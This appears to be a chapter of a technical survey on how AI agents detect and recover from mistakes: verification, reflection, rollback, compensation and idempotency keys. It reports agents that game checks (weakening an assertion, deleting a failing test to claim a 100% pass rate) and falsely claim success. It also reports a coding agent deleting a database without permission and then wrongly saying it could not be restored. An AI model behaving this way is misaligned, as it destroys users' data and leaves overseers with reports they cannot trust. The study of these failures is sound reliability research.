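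Checking an answer against the tools' records works better than asking a model whether it seems right. Kaynar and colleagues first tried the second approach, using a model to decide whether an agent's final answer was a fabrication. Of the 118 answers it rejected, 46 were wrong and 39 were correct. They then moved most of the checking into ordinary code:

1. For tasks that call for a total, average or count, the code recalculates it from the data the agent retrieved.
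2. The code looks for the answer's main values in the tool results, and rejects the answer if it finds none of them.
3. If the answer contains nothing to check, the code asks the agent to restate it.
4. A model examines only what remains, and considers only whether the agent has answered a different question.

An agent could revise a rejected answer once, and a stronger model monitored the steps after any error and gave advice. Together, these measures raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrications from 17.3% to 10.8%. They added an average of 6.4 model calls to runs of about 11 steps. But an agent that adds up half a file correctly would still pass the first two checks, because the code has access only to the rows the agent retrieved.

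Tests of the outcome have a similar gap, since they check only what somebody thought to include. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim et al., 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest folder it could find. The project passed its test, but the folder had held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and weeks of computation were lost.

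A judge that reads the whole run might catch the deletion, but judges are poor at finding where a run went wrong. Rahman and colleagues had people mark the first mistake in long runs, then asked six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find it. The highest accuracy was 26.8% on software tasks and 32.3% on other computer tasks. In 38.5% of runs, the agent never detected its first mistake.

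Training can help a model locate mistakes. Rahman and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Scout, that did this better than any of the six. When they used it to choose the best of several finished attempts, success on one set of computer tasks rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. That method suits work that an agent can repeat in separate copies of a system, but not actions such as sending Dana's refund, which the shop can't try several times before choosing the best result.

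Giving a judge better access to the evidence brings a smaller gain. *CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) let a model call up the screenshots from before and after any step of a failed desktop run. With this access, Gemini 2.5 Pro found the exact step where the failure began in 29.2% of 144 runs and came within two steps in 47.9%. When it read each run in a single pass, it found the exact step in 20.8%.

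An agent can waste many steps if it misidentifies the step that caused an error. In 24% of the failed coding runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent detected that something was wrong but spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong problem. Those runs accounted for 39% of all the steps agents took after a run was past recovery.

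## Repair by reflection

Agents that notice a mistake often repair the wrong problem, as Zhao and colleagues found in their coding runs. To reduce this risk, developers use reflection, in which the agent writes down what went wrong before it tries again. After refunding order 4471 by mistake, the shop's agent might write that it confused two similar order numbers and should compare the item's name with Dana's message next time. The note doesn't recover the money; it only affects the agent's next attempt, which a wrong diagnosis can make worse.

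### The loop in Reflexion

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, introduced the best-known version of the method. The model's weights stay the same throughout, and all the learning happens through text in its context:

1. **Attempt.** The agent works on the task and produces a run, τₜ.
2. **Feedback.** An evaluator *M*ₑ scores the run, *r*ₜ = *M*ₑ(τₜ). The evaluator can be a fixed rule, a set of tests or another model, and the score may be only "pass" or "fail".
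3. **Written diagnosis.** A model reads the run, the score and any earlier notes. It then writes what went wrong and what to do differently.
4. **Storage.** The note goes into a memory that usually holds only the last one to three notes.
5. **Next attempt.** The task starts again from the beginning with the notes in the agent's context. The loop ends when the evaluator accepts a run.

In one simulated household task, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up a mug from the first desk, tried to use a lamp at the second desk, and failed. In its reflection, the agent noted that the lamp was on the first desk and that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. On the second attempt, it went straight to the first desk and succeeded.

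With this loop, an agent built on GPT-3 completed 130 of 134 household tasks in ALFWorld within 12 rounds of retries. The evaluator was a simple rule that triggered reflection when the agent kept getting the same response to the same action, or took more than 30 actions. An agent that retried without reflecting stopped improving after six or seven attempts.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a recent model, Qwen3.8-27B, completes 96.3% of ALFWorld tasks without any reflection. In the same paper, Reflexion with at most two attempts per task raised the average success rate over three benchmarks for two models, but lowered DeepSeek-V3's from 62.9% to 58.1%.

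Reflexion also depended on starting over. Before each new attempt at a household task, the simulator put every object back in its place. Dana's shop can't be reset this way because the payment service has already sent the $180. Even with resets, the method did not always help. On 100 simulated shopping requests, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts because the agent showed no sign of improving and its reflections were unhelpful.

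### Correcting earlier actions within a run

An agent that can't restart has to make its repairs as it goes along. Zeng, Rajkumar and colleagues (2025), in *Reflect before Act*, describe a method for this called REBACT. Despite the paper's title, the agent reflects on actions that have already run. At each step, a single model call does three things:

1. It reads the user's request and the actions and observations so far.
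2. It judges whether an earlier action was wrong and, if so, writes a corrected version.
3. It proposes the next action.

If there is a correction, the harness executes that. Otherwise it executes the proposed next action.

Zeng and colleagues compared REBACT with ReAct and with ADaPT, a method that breaks a failed task into smaller ones. All three used Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Tasks | ReAct | ADaPT | REBACT | REBACT's model calls |
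|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, 100 shopping requests | 29% | 37% | 61% | 57% fewer than ADaPT |
| ALFWorld, 134 household tasks | 91.8% | 83.6% | 98.5% | 26% fewer than ReAct |
| TextCraft, 200 crafting tasks | 80% | 99% | 99.5% | About the same as ADaPT |

The largest gain came on shopping requests, where Reflexion, using a much weaker model, had made no progress. On TextCraft, the lead over ADaPT is one task out of 200, although the paper calls it significant. The share of calls spent on corrections ranged from 8.7% in ALFWorld to 22.8% in TextCraft, where the agent often tried to fetch items that it had to make.

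ReAct and ADaPT ran with prompts from their original papers. REBACT's prompt for the household tasks spelled out rules such as holding only one item at a time, so some of its advantage may come from the prompt rather than from reflection.

A correction in REBACT is a new action, and it doesn't remove the effects of the old one. This works well if a shopping agent has selected the wrong size, because clicking the right size replaces the first choice. If the shop's agent corrected its refund this way, it would send Dana $40 for the kettle and leave her with the $180 as well. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that some actions can't be corrected and that the method depends on feedback from the environment.

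### Correction without outside feedback

Models are much less reliable at correcting themselves when they have only their own earlier answer to work from. Jie Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that models often failed to improve their reasoning this way. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), which reviews that work, adds that accuracy sometimes fell.

Reflexion's own tests had given a similar warning. Shinn and colleagues had GPT-4 write programs for 50 hard problems in the language Rust, with and without tests that the model wrote for itself:

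| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 60% |
| Reflection without tests | 52% |
| Tests without reflection | 60% |
| Tests and reflection | 68% |

Without tests, the agent couldn't tell when its program was already correct, so it kept editing the program and sometimes broke it. However, each eight-point difference represents only four problems. Tests that the model writes itself can also be wrong. On one set of Python problems, 16.3% of the programs that passed the model's tests were incorrect, and Reflexion scored below GPT-4 alone (77.1% against 80.1%).

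Research from 2025 and 2026 gives a more detailed account of the problem, but doesn't show that newer models have overcome it:

- Models correct other people's errors more readily than their own. *The Self-Correction Illusion* cites work by Tsui (2025), who called this the "self-correction blind spot" and found that simply adding the word "Wait" could prompt a correction. Tsui traced the gap to a shortage of examples of self-correction in training data.
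- Better models don't necessarily correct more of their mistakes. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), weaker models fixed their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. The paper suggests that the stronger model's remaining errors were harder to fix.
- A second try often fails in the same way as the first. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) tested models on an open-ended task with set rules, and 85.36% of the reflection rounds repeated the original kind of failure.
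- Revising without new information works much like answering again from scratch, according to *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), which compared models with people doing the same revisions.

The effect may vary by task, as *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (October 2026), a study of six frontier models, still described self-correction without outside feedback as limited.

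Most of these studies look at single answers. *BenchTrace* (2026) tested reflection on recorded agent runs and divided it into detecting a failure, locating it and diagnosing it. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B misjudged only 6% of cases when detecting failures. But each model got all three stages right in fewer than 30% of cases, and wrong diagnoses were the most common reason they fell short.

Even a little outside feedback can help. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, used ordinary code to check the runs of agents built on small models. The code recalculated any total the agent had reported and confirmed that the agent had made every required tool call. When a run failed a check, the system returned it to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, and let the agent continue from there with one of several kinds of advice. These are the results for 55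 runs that had gone wrong:

| What the agent received after the rollback | Runs recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16% |
| An instruction to check its work | 36% |
| The name of the failed check | 45% |
| The details of the error, with figures | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

Dubey found that naming the failed check raised overall task success from 52% to 73% across 120 runs. It broke no correct runs, because the checks hadn't flagged any. After Dubey corrected for multiple comparisons, naming the check was the only advice that clearly beat a plain retry, but the differences between the kinds of advice are too small to rank them. Agents that received detailed messages did no better than agents that received only the name of the check, even though 26 of the 55 detailed messages contained the correct total.

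### Invented causes

A reflection is a model's guess about why it failed, and the model can hallucinate the cause. In an example from *MAR* (2025), a Reflexion agent had to write a function called "double_the_difference" that would return the sum of the squares of the positive odd numbers in a list. After a failed attempt, the agent wrote that the function should double the difference between the elements, a task it had apparently guessed from the name. It then rewrote the whole program to do that.

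Once such a note is in memory, it can mislead later attempts. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examines old Reflexion logs from ALFWorld, in which the agent used GPT-3.5 Turbo. In 16 of the 50 tasks that needed reflection, at least half of the later notes nearly repeated earlier ones. None of the 121 notes from those 16 tasks named the object the agent was supposed to handle. In one task, the agent had to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its notes were about a tomato and a microwave.

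A score of exactly zero is surprising, and it could also result from matching the logs to the wrong tasks. When Dixit and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4o-mini, every note named the right object, but the agent still solved only two of the 16 tasks.

The researchers also ran the older model again with its memory wiped before each attempt. It solved two of the tasks on the first attempt, which had taken seven and eight attempts in the original logs. It did not solve the other 14 within ten attempts, so false notes weren't the only obstacle. The paper is inconsistent about whether the original agent had eventually solved those 14.

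Dixit and colleagues then had a program extract evidence from each failed run and add it to the reflection prompt. This evidence consisted of actions that had produced the response "Nothing happens" and actions that the agent had repeated. The share of notes naming the right object rose to 86%, though the new prompt also restated the task, which would have made the object easier to name. The agent solved three of the 16 tasks.

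Wrong diagnoses are also common in software repair. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) reports hallucinations in 590 of 812 repairs written by models (72.7%), including many that misidentified the faulty part of the program. Successful repairs tended to come with more accurate intermediate work, such as predictions of which lines a test would run, but the study doesn't establish that one caused the other.

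An agent may also change its next action without correcting the false belief that caused the error. The agents that Wang and colleagues studied typically did this when they responded to a problem at all. Suppose the shop's agent wrongly believes that order 4471 is for the kettle. If the payment service rejects the refund, the agent may try a different card or a smaller amount, but it will still be trying to refund the wrong order.

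Removing a false belief from an agent's notes can improve its later actions. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) examined agents that kept notes in text files as they learned. One had recorded that it couldn't reliably stack blocks by placing them and should throw them instead. This was false, and when the researchers erased it, the agent built significantly taller towers.

*Failure Recovery via Belief Updates and World Modeling for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) tries to make such revisions part of the repair. Its system, Belief Weaver, keeps several possible explanations for a failure and changes its confidence in each as evidence comes in. In one coding task, the evidence made a missing check in the program a less likely cause and a problem with how it handled fuel a more likely one, which led to a partial repair. In another, the system became more confident that a server wasn't starting properly.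 The agent got the server to start, but the next test couldn't connect to it and the score didn't improve.

### False reports about repairs

After the wrong refund, the shop's agent could tell Dana that it had corrected the payment when it had only written a note about it. Advani found that the share of failed customer-service runs that ended with such a false claim of success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking is trained to reason at length, but in these runs its reasoning explained why the action should have worked and didn't check whether it had.

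A false report can also affect the agent's later decisions. *Coupling Planning with Episodic Memory in LLM Agents for Software Issue Resolution* (2026) warns that if an agent updates its plan whenever it believes it has succeeded, unverified claims end up in its memory and guide its next repair. The paper cites an evaluation in which agents predicted success on 77% of tasks and achieved it on 22%.

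A passing test may not mean that the agent has repaired anything. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes an agent assigned to repair failing software tests. One test required a value to equal 5, and the agent changed it to accept almost any value. In another case, the agent deleted a test after repeatedly failing to repair it. The final report gave a 100% pass rate for the remaining tests.

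An agent can also "repair" something that was never wrong. In a test from *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol was managing two quarantined files that might contain malware. The operator falsely told it that it had quarantined them by mistake and ordered it to release them. The agent first refused because the report that the files were safe lacked the verification required by company policy. When the operator insisted, it released both files. It then checked that the release had worked, but not whether releasing them was right.

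An agent can be wrong about whether a repair is possible at all. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a database without permission while Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was using the agent. It falsely told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but Replit's checkpoints later reversed the deletion. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Replit spokesperson Patrick Purvis says the agent "hallucinated" the claim.

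This is the company's own account, but in it the company admits that its product misled a customer. A user might have believed the agent and given up on the data or started rebuilding it by hand. IT Brew reports that Replit responded by making the agent search the company's documentation so that it would give users more accurate information. A harness could also show the agent a list of the available checkpoints, so that it would have less need to guess.

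### Combining reflection with rollback

Reflection alone leaves the effects of a mistake in place. Rollback removes them, but if it also restores the agent's earlier context, the agent may make the same mistake again. Yu, Yao and colleagues combine the two in Rollback-Induced Reflection. The system saves a checkpoint before each action and then has to decide when to roll back, where to resume and what to remember.

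**When to review.** The agent can request a rollback at any time by giving a reason. The system also schedules reviews, in case the agent doesn't notice that it is stuck. In either case, a reviewer, which uses the same model as the agent, decides whether to continue or go back. If it decides to continue, it rates the urgency of the next review, ρ, from 0 to 1. The number of steps until that review is

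*L* = *L*ₘᵢₙ + (1 − ρ)(*L*ₘₐₓ − *L*ₘᵢₙ)

Under the paper's limits, the most urgent cases get another review after 4 steps and the least urgent after 8.

To decide where the agent should resume, the model first picks the part of the run that probably contains the cause of the problem. It then compares the checkpoints in that part and chooses the latest one without the problem, so that the agent loses as little good work as possible.

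After a rollback, the agent keeps four kinds of information: the goal, facts about the environment, milestones from earlier attempts, and an explanation of the latest failure. It does not keep notes about its current situation, such as "I am holding the bottle", because the rollback may have made them false.

In one successful run, the agent had to put a soap bottle in a toilet but put a spray bottle there instead. The system went back to a point before the agent had picked up the spray bottle but kept the list of cabinets the agent had already searched. The agent then tried the countertop, where it found the soap bottle.

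Yu, Yao and colleagues compared the full method with each of its parts on 271 tasks from ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments:

| Model | Neither | Reflection only | Rollback only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 31.4% | 34.0% | 35.4% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.9% | 70.5% | 69.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 79.7% |

With DeepSeek-V3, combining reflection and rollback gained 8.9 percentage points over the plain agent, more than twice the sum of the gains from each alone. With Qwen3-14B, the combination beat rollback alone by only about three tasks. With DeepSeek-V3, the combination rolled back an average of 0.92 times per task and made 9.9 extra model calls, compared with 8.1 for reflection alone and 11.8 for rollback alone.

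The combination wasn't always best. On GAIA's general assistant tasks, Reflexion scored 52.6% with Qwen3.8-27B and the full method scored 50.7%. The researchers suggest that the 24-step limit left too little time to benefit from a rollback.

A false diagnosis can also remain in memory after a rollback. In one failed run, the agent had to clean a cloth and put it on a countertop. It began by picking up a hand towel, and since it could hold only one object, every attempt to pick up the cloth produced the response "Nothing happens". The reviewer attributed the failures to the sink and the other objects, and the system recorded in memory that the agent couldn't pick up the cloth. The first three rollbacks returned to a point where the agent was already holding the towel. The fourth returned to the start, when its hand was empty, but the false note was still in memory and the agent picked up the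 towel again. It used up its 100 steps after nine rollbacks.

In another run, the diagnosis was too vague to be useful. The agent had a recipe that called for mixing paper with red paint. When it couldn't pick up the paper, it told itself in its reflections to find the correct name or method. It read the recipe 13 times and tried 39 ways of referring to the paper, but never tried mixing the paper with the paint.

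The rollbacks in these experiments covered only the simulated environment, the agent's context and its local files.

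## Undoing effects outside the agent

Rolling back an agent's context and local files doesn't recover the $180 that the shop refunded by mistake. Recovering the money takes another action in the payment service, and the service has to support that action. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information from one task to the next, and describes rollback as the rarest capability.

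### Checkpoints, inverse actions and compensation

There are three main ways to undo an action. The first is to restore a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of state. A checkpoint of files lets a system put back whatever the agent deleted or overwrote. A checkpoint of a process also includes the running program's memory, so the program can resume from the point where it was saved. Restoring either kind requires control of the machine that holds the state.

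The second is an *inverse action*, such as removing a label the agent added to an order. The third, for actions with no exact inverse, is *compensation*, such as a new charge to recover a mistaken refund.

A task with several steps may need several of these. Suppose Dana decides to exchange her broken $40 kettle for a $55 model. The agent has three things to do, and the last one fails:

| Step | Result | How to undo it |
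|---|---|---|
| 1. Create order 4502 for the new kettle | Succeeds | Cancel order 4502 |
| 2. Charge Dana the $15 difference | Succeeds | Refund $15 |
| 3. Book a courier | Fails, because the kettle has just sold out | Nothing to undo |

The system should undo the steps in reverse order, refunding the $15 before it cancels the order. If it cancelled the order first, the payment service might no longer have an open order to refund. Once both steps are undone, Dana has paid nothing extra but still has a broken kettle, so the agent has to offer her another model or refund the $40.

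This is the procedure of a saga. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, devised it because a long transaction can hold on to database resources and delay shorter ones, whereas other transactions can run between the steps of a saga. Let *T*ᵢ be a step and *C*ᵢ its compensating transaction. If the saga fails after step *j*, the database runs

*T*₁, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₁

In Dana's exchange, that sequence is *T*₁, *T*₂, *C*₂, *C*₁. The database guarantees that it will either complete every step or run the compensations for the steps it has completed. But others can act on the unfinished work. The warehouse might see order 4502 and print a delivery label before the agent cancels the order.

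### Undoing from a log

A programmer who writes a saga knows the steps in advance, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes along. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, therefore build the undo sequence from a log of what the agent has done:

1. **Record.** RAC logs each tool call, its inputs and its result.
2. **Retry.** If a call fails and the error looks temporary, RAC waits and repeats the call.
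3. **Find an alternative.** If that doesn't work, a model looks for another tool that could do the job.
4. **Undo.** If there is no working alternative, RAC goes through the log in reverse and runs the compensating action for each completed call.
5. **Report.** RAC adds an account of the failure and the repairs to the agent's context, and the agent continues from there.

To undo a flight booking, RAC needs the name of the tool that cancels flights and the location of the confirmation number. The developer can specify both, or the tool's description can name its compensating tool. Otherwise, RAC queries a model. The log determines the order of the undo steps, so the agent doesn't have to work out how to recover from the failure. In most of the experiments, however, a model chose the compensating tools and their inputs.

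Perera and colleagues compared RAC with a plain ReAct agent and with the same agent given instructions for recovery. They also tested SagaLLM, which uses a model to plan the whole task and its compensations in advance. These are the results on τ²-bench with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Tasks | Plain agent | Agent with instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 82%, 52 s, 48k tokens | 82%, 69 s, 62k | 97%, 76 s, 80k | 97%, 50 s, 77k |
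| Retail | 90%, 28 s, 49k | 91%, 30 s, 52k | 98%, 65 s, 71k | 100%, 22 s, 66k |
| Telecom | 45%, 16 s, 49k | Not reported | 100%, 32 s, 100k | 99%, 58 s, 176k |

RAC used 1.3 to 3.6 times as many tokens as the plain agent. The success rates include runs in which the agent gave up without leaving any unwanted effects. In the telecom tasks, RAC completed 99% of the runs in full and SagaLLM only 2%, which probably explains much of RAC's extra token use there.

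The paper's main claim, that RAC is 1.5 to 8 times as efficient as other methods on complex problems, is based on comparisons with SagaLLM. On five planning tasks, RAC used 9,000 to 33,000 tokens per task and SagaLLM used 52,000 to 250,000. But SagaLLM's published code didn't run properly, so Perera and colleagues modified it. The plain agent also succeeded in all 15 of its runs on these tasks, using at most 24,000 tokens.

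The researchers then added three tasks with failures that the instructions didn't mention, and ran each three times:

| Task | Plain agent | Agent with instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule jobs on machines that fail temporarily | 0/3 | 3/3 | 1/3 | 3/3 |
| Schedule jobs on machines that fail permanently | 0/3 | 0/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 |
| Book flights for three people when the third booking always fails | 0/3 | 0/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

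The flight task is the best test of compensation, because the agent has to cancel two successful bookings. RAC managed this in two of three runs. The paper lists 15 compensations for RAC on this task, although one attempt needs only two. With the stronger model GPT-5.4, RAC and all the other systems failed the task every time. Perera and colleagues attribute such declines to hallucinations. Three runs are too few to establish a cause or to show that RAC can reliably undo a series of actions.

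RAC can also undo too little or too much. If it can't find a compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This is sensible for a command that prints text, but RAC would treat an email to the wrong Dana the same way. When RAC undoes a task, it undoes all of it. If the agent had begun the exchange by refunding the $40 for the broken kettle, RAC would try to take that money back, even though the shop owes it to Dana.

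Errors can be much worse when a model plans the compensation. In a test run without limits, using the task with permanent machine failures, SagaLLM kept revising its plan and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. It stopped without finishing the task after using 5 million tokens.

### Restoring context and files together

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, use checkpoints instead of compensation. Each time the model makes a decision, their system saves

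*d*ₜ = (*c*ₜ, *s*ₜ)

where *c*ₜ is the agent's context and *s*ₜ is the state of the files in its workspace. An agent that is stuck can ask for a list of checkpoints, choose one and write a note about what it has learned. The system restores the context and files from that checkpoint, and adds the note to the context. It doesn't rerun the steps before the checkpoint, because it has their results on record.

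Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on 82 engineering assignments, each with 5 to 12 requirements. Whenever an agent submitted its work, a program identified the first requirement it hadn't met. A run ended when the agent succeeded or failed the same requirement five times in a row. The success rates, averaged over three runs, were:

| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
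| Start over with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

The difference between AgentRewind and starting over was statistically significant for GPT-5.4 but not for GPT-5.4 mini. The researchers built this benchmark themselves, and its assignments contain many operations that ordinary tools can't undo, which may favour rollback. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 command-line tasks, AgentRewind succeeded on 83.1%, compared with 78.7% for continuing, a difference of four tasks.

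One assignment shows how returning to a point partway through a task can help. The agent had to repair a library for reading astronomical images and then catalogue a set of files, leaving six deliberately damaged test files unchanged. It ran the cataloguing program with the wrong setting, which overwrote all six. An agent that continued from there made new damaged files, but they didn't match the originals. Starting over restored the originals but discarded the repairs to the library, and none of 26 new attempts met every requirement. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the point just before it ran the cataloguing program, which recovered the six files and kept the repairs. It then ran the program again with the correct setting.

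A rollback needs to restore both the context and the files. With GPT-5.4, success fell from 87.8% to 65.9% when the system restored only the files, and to 43.9% when it restored only the context. Restoring only the context was less successful than continuing without any rollback (62.2%), probably because the restored context described files that had since changed. Removing the agent's note also reduced success, to 51.2%.

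The paper doesn't report how much time or how many tokens AgentRewind uses. The system saves the workspace after every model call and tool call, and the researchers didn't limit either in their experiments, so some of the gain may come from doing more work. In another test, they restarted each of 50 failed runs from the same point with and without AgentRewind. The agent recovered in 30% of cases with it and 8% without.

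AgentRewind restores only the workspace. It could recover a spreadsheet where the shop's agent had recorded its refunds, but it could not reverse the refunds.

### The lost acknowledgement

Before undoing or retrying an action, a system needs to determine whether it happened. Suppose the payment service charges Dana $15, but the connection drops before the confirmation reaches the agent. The agent receives only a timeout, as it would if the request had never arrived. If it retries the payment, the service may charge Dana another $15, for a total of $30.

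*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents recover from this situation. (Two of the researchers also worked on *The Verifier Tax*.) It used 12 simulated business tasks, including renewing a subscription, transferring money and sending an urgent alert. The main study combined two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, with two agent frameworks and three recovery methods, and ran each combination 20 times on each task, for a total of 2,880 paired trials. Each pair included a normal run and a run with the same starting conditions in which the service made a change but its confirmation was lost.

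Pairing the runs separates an agent's ability to recover from its ability to do the task at all. Let *C*ᵢ be 1 if the normal run in pair *i* succeeded, and *F*ᵢ be 1 if the run with the fault succeeded. Each is otherwise 0. The recovery rate is

Σ *C*ᵢ*F*ᵢ / Σ *C*ᵢ

The agents succeeded in 2,406 of the 2,880 normal runs (83.5%). Of the 2,406 runs with the fault that were paired with those successes, 1,124 also succeeded, a recovery rate of 46.7%. A run with a duplicate effect, such as a second charge, counted as a failure.

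With plain retry, which repeated a failed call up to three times, 53.3% of the trials produced a duplicate effect. This figure depends heavily on the choice of tasks. In five tasks where the service had no protection against repeats, every trial produced a duplicate. In a task of labelling a software release in Git, every trial recovered, because Git rejects duplicate labels.

In the main study, the fault always came after the change had gone through, so an agent that never retried would have avoided every duplicate. But never retrying fails if the request never arrived. In a later test with larger models, plain retry recovered in 78.4% of cases when Sah and colleagues made requests fail before any change, and in 21.5% when the confirmation was lost after the change.

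### Idempotency keys

Services can make retries safe by accepting an *idempotency key*, a label that identifies the intended action. Suppose the agent sends the $15 charge with the key "exchange-4502". The payment service stores the key with the outcome of the charge. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored outcome instead of charging Dana again. The agent can therefore repeat the request until it gets an answer.

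Each service sets its own rules for these keys. According to *Idempotent requests* by Stripe, the payment company returns an error if a repeated request's details differ from the original's. Stripe may delete a key after at least 24 hours, and using the same key after that starts a new request. The billing service Chargebee recognises repeats for only 30 minutes, according to its own *Idempotent requests*. If an agent resumes a task the next morning, its keys may no longer prevent duplicate actions.

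In UndoBench, keys worked very well where the service supported them. Recovery rose from 40% to 100% for the subscription renewal and from 65% to 100% for the money transfer. But only three of the 12 tasks involved a service that accepted keys, and plain retry already recovered every time in the third. The overall results were:

| Recovery method | Recovery rate | Trials with a duplicate effect |
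|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Idempotency keys | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| A local record of calls, with no way to inspect the service | 43.9% | 51.7% |

Keys produced a gain of 10.7 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 24.2 points, so the gain was not statistically established. The thousands of trials covered only 12 tasks, and repeating a task adds little evidence about how other tasks would turn out.

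Sah and colleagues repeated the study with two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, which together succeeded in 79.2% of normal runs. With plain retry, their recovery rate was 21.5%, lower than the smaller models' 42.8%, and 58.4% of trials produced a duplicate. Keys raised the recovery rate to 33.2%, but the gain narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

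The gain was limited mostly because some services ignored the keys. When the researchers made all 12 tasks accept them, the commercial models recovered in 97.2% of cases and produced no duplicates. In the remaining 21 failures, the models returned empty or invalid responses.

Keys don't help if a service fails partway through a change. Sah and colleagues tested this on four tasks, and neither plain retry nor keys recovered any runs. Checking the service's state before retrying recovered every run of one task, switching traffic to a new version of a website, but none of the other three. In the Git task, the interrupted operation had left behind a lock file that blocked further changes, and checking the state didn't remove it.

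Keys can also block an action that the agent means to repeat. UndoBench builds each key from the task, the tool and its inputs, so two identical calls in the same task get the same key. If Dana had bought two $15 lids and was owed a refund for each, a service could wrongly treat the second refund as a retry of the first.

### When checking first is not enough

Many recent models check whether a call took effect before repeating it, which plain retry does not do. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on simulated services such as payments, email and social media. When a change had gone through but its confirmation was lost, six leading models usually looked for the change before deciding whether to try again, and they produced a duplicate in only 0.5% of runs. Two weaker models produced duplicates in 18% of runs.

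The task instructions included a one-sentence request that each action happen exactly once. When Li removed it for six of the models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% across the faults that an immediate check could resolve.

Checking doesn't help if the first request is still on its way. The agent looks for the charge, finds nothing and sends a second request, and then both go through. The six leading models produced duplicates in 56% of these runs. In another set of runs, the network delivered a single request twice without reporting an error, and 74% of those runs produced duplicates.

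Li proves that no agent can solve the first problem by checking alone unless it knows the longest time a request can take. Suppose a request times out at time *t*₀. In one case it never runs, and in another it runs after a delay δ. An agent that always completes the task in the first case must resend the request within some time *T*. If a change takes up to λ to become visible, and δ is greater than *T* + λ, the agent can't tell the two cases apart before it resends the request. So it also resends in the second case, and the action happens twice.

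Waiting before the check can help if delays are short and predictable. When the delay was always 90 seconds, waiting two minutes produced the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour succeeded in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes. Automatically attaching keys to every action succeeded in 94% of these runs, which took an average of 1.5 minutes.

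Making keys available for every action that needed them reduced duplicates for all three faults, even when the agents had to attach the keys themselves. These are the duplicate rates for four models, one of them weaker than the rest:

| Fault | Keys on a few services | Keys available for every action |
|---|---|---|
| The confirmation was lost | 9% | 4% |
| The first request was still on its way | 61% | 9% |
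| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

In the runs where the first request was still on its way, retrying with the original key never produced a duplicate. The agent caused duplicates when it sent the first request without a key or invented a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one. The harness could prevent both mistakes by creating one key for each intended action and attaching it to every attempt.

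When the software between the agent and the service automatically retried failed requests without idempotency keys, the share of runs with the right result fell from 72% to 50%, because the duplicates occurred before the model received any sign of a problem.

Agents sometimes produce fewer duplicates when they can't look up their past actions. In runs with faults, leading models produced duplicates 13% of the time when the service offered no lookup, and about 30% when it did. Models with a lookup trusted its result even though it might be out of date, while those without one usually asked a human operator, who could see what had happened.

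Agents also rarely report the duplicates they cause. In Li's main experiment, the agent reported that it had completed the task in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate. If Dana paid twice, the agent's report would probably not alert the shop.

### Repeated actions after a restore

Restoring a checkpoint can cause the same kind of duplicate. Suppose the system saves a checkpoint, and then the agent charges Dana $15 and crashes. The system restores the checkpoint, which has no record of the charge, so the agent charges her again. An idempotency key would prevent this only if the second request carried the same key. If the agent makes up its own keys, it may well produce a different one, because a model doesn't always generate the same text twice, even with settings meant to make its output repeatable.

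*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Claude Code running Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that recognised repeated transfers by their reference numbers. The agent produced a duplicate transfer in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 trials without a restore. The paper also collected user reports of related problems, including duplicate emails and repeated charges, in 12 agent frameworks and coding tools. None of the 12 guaranteed that a tool call would take effect only once.

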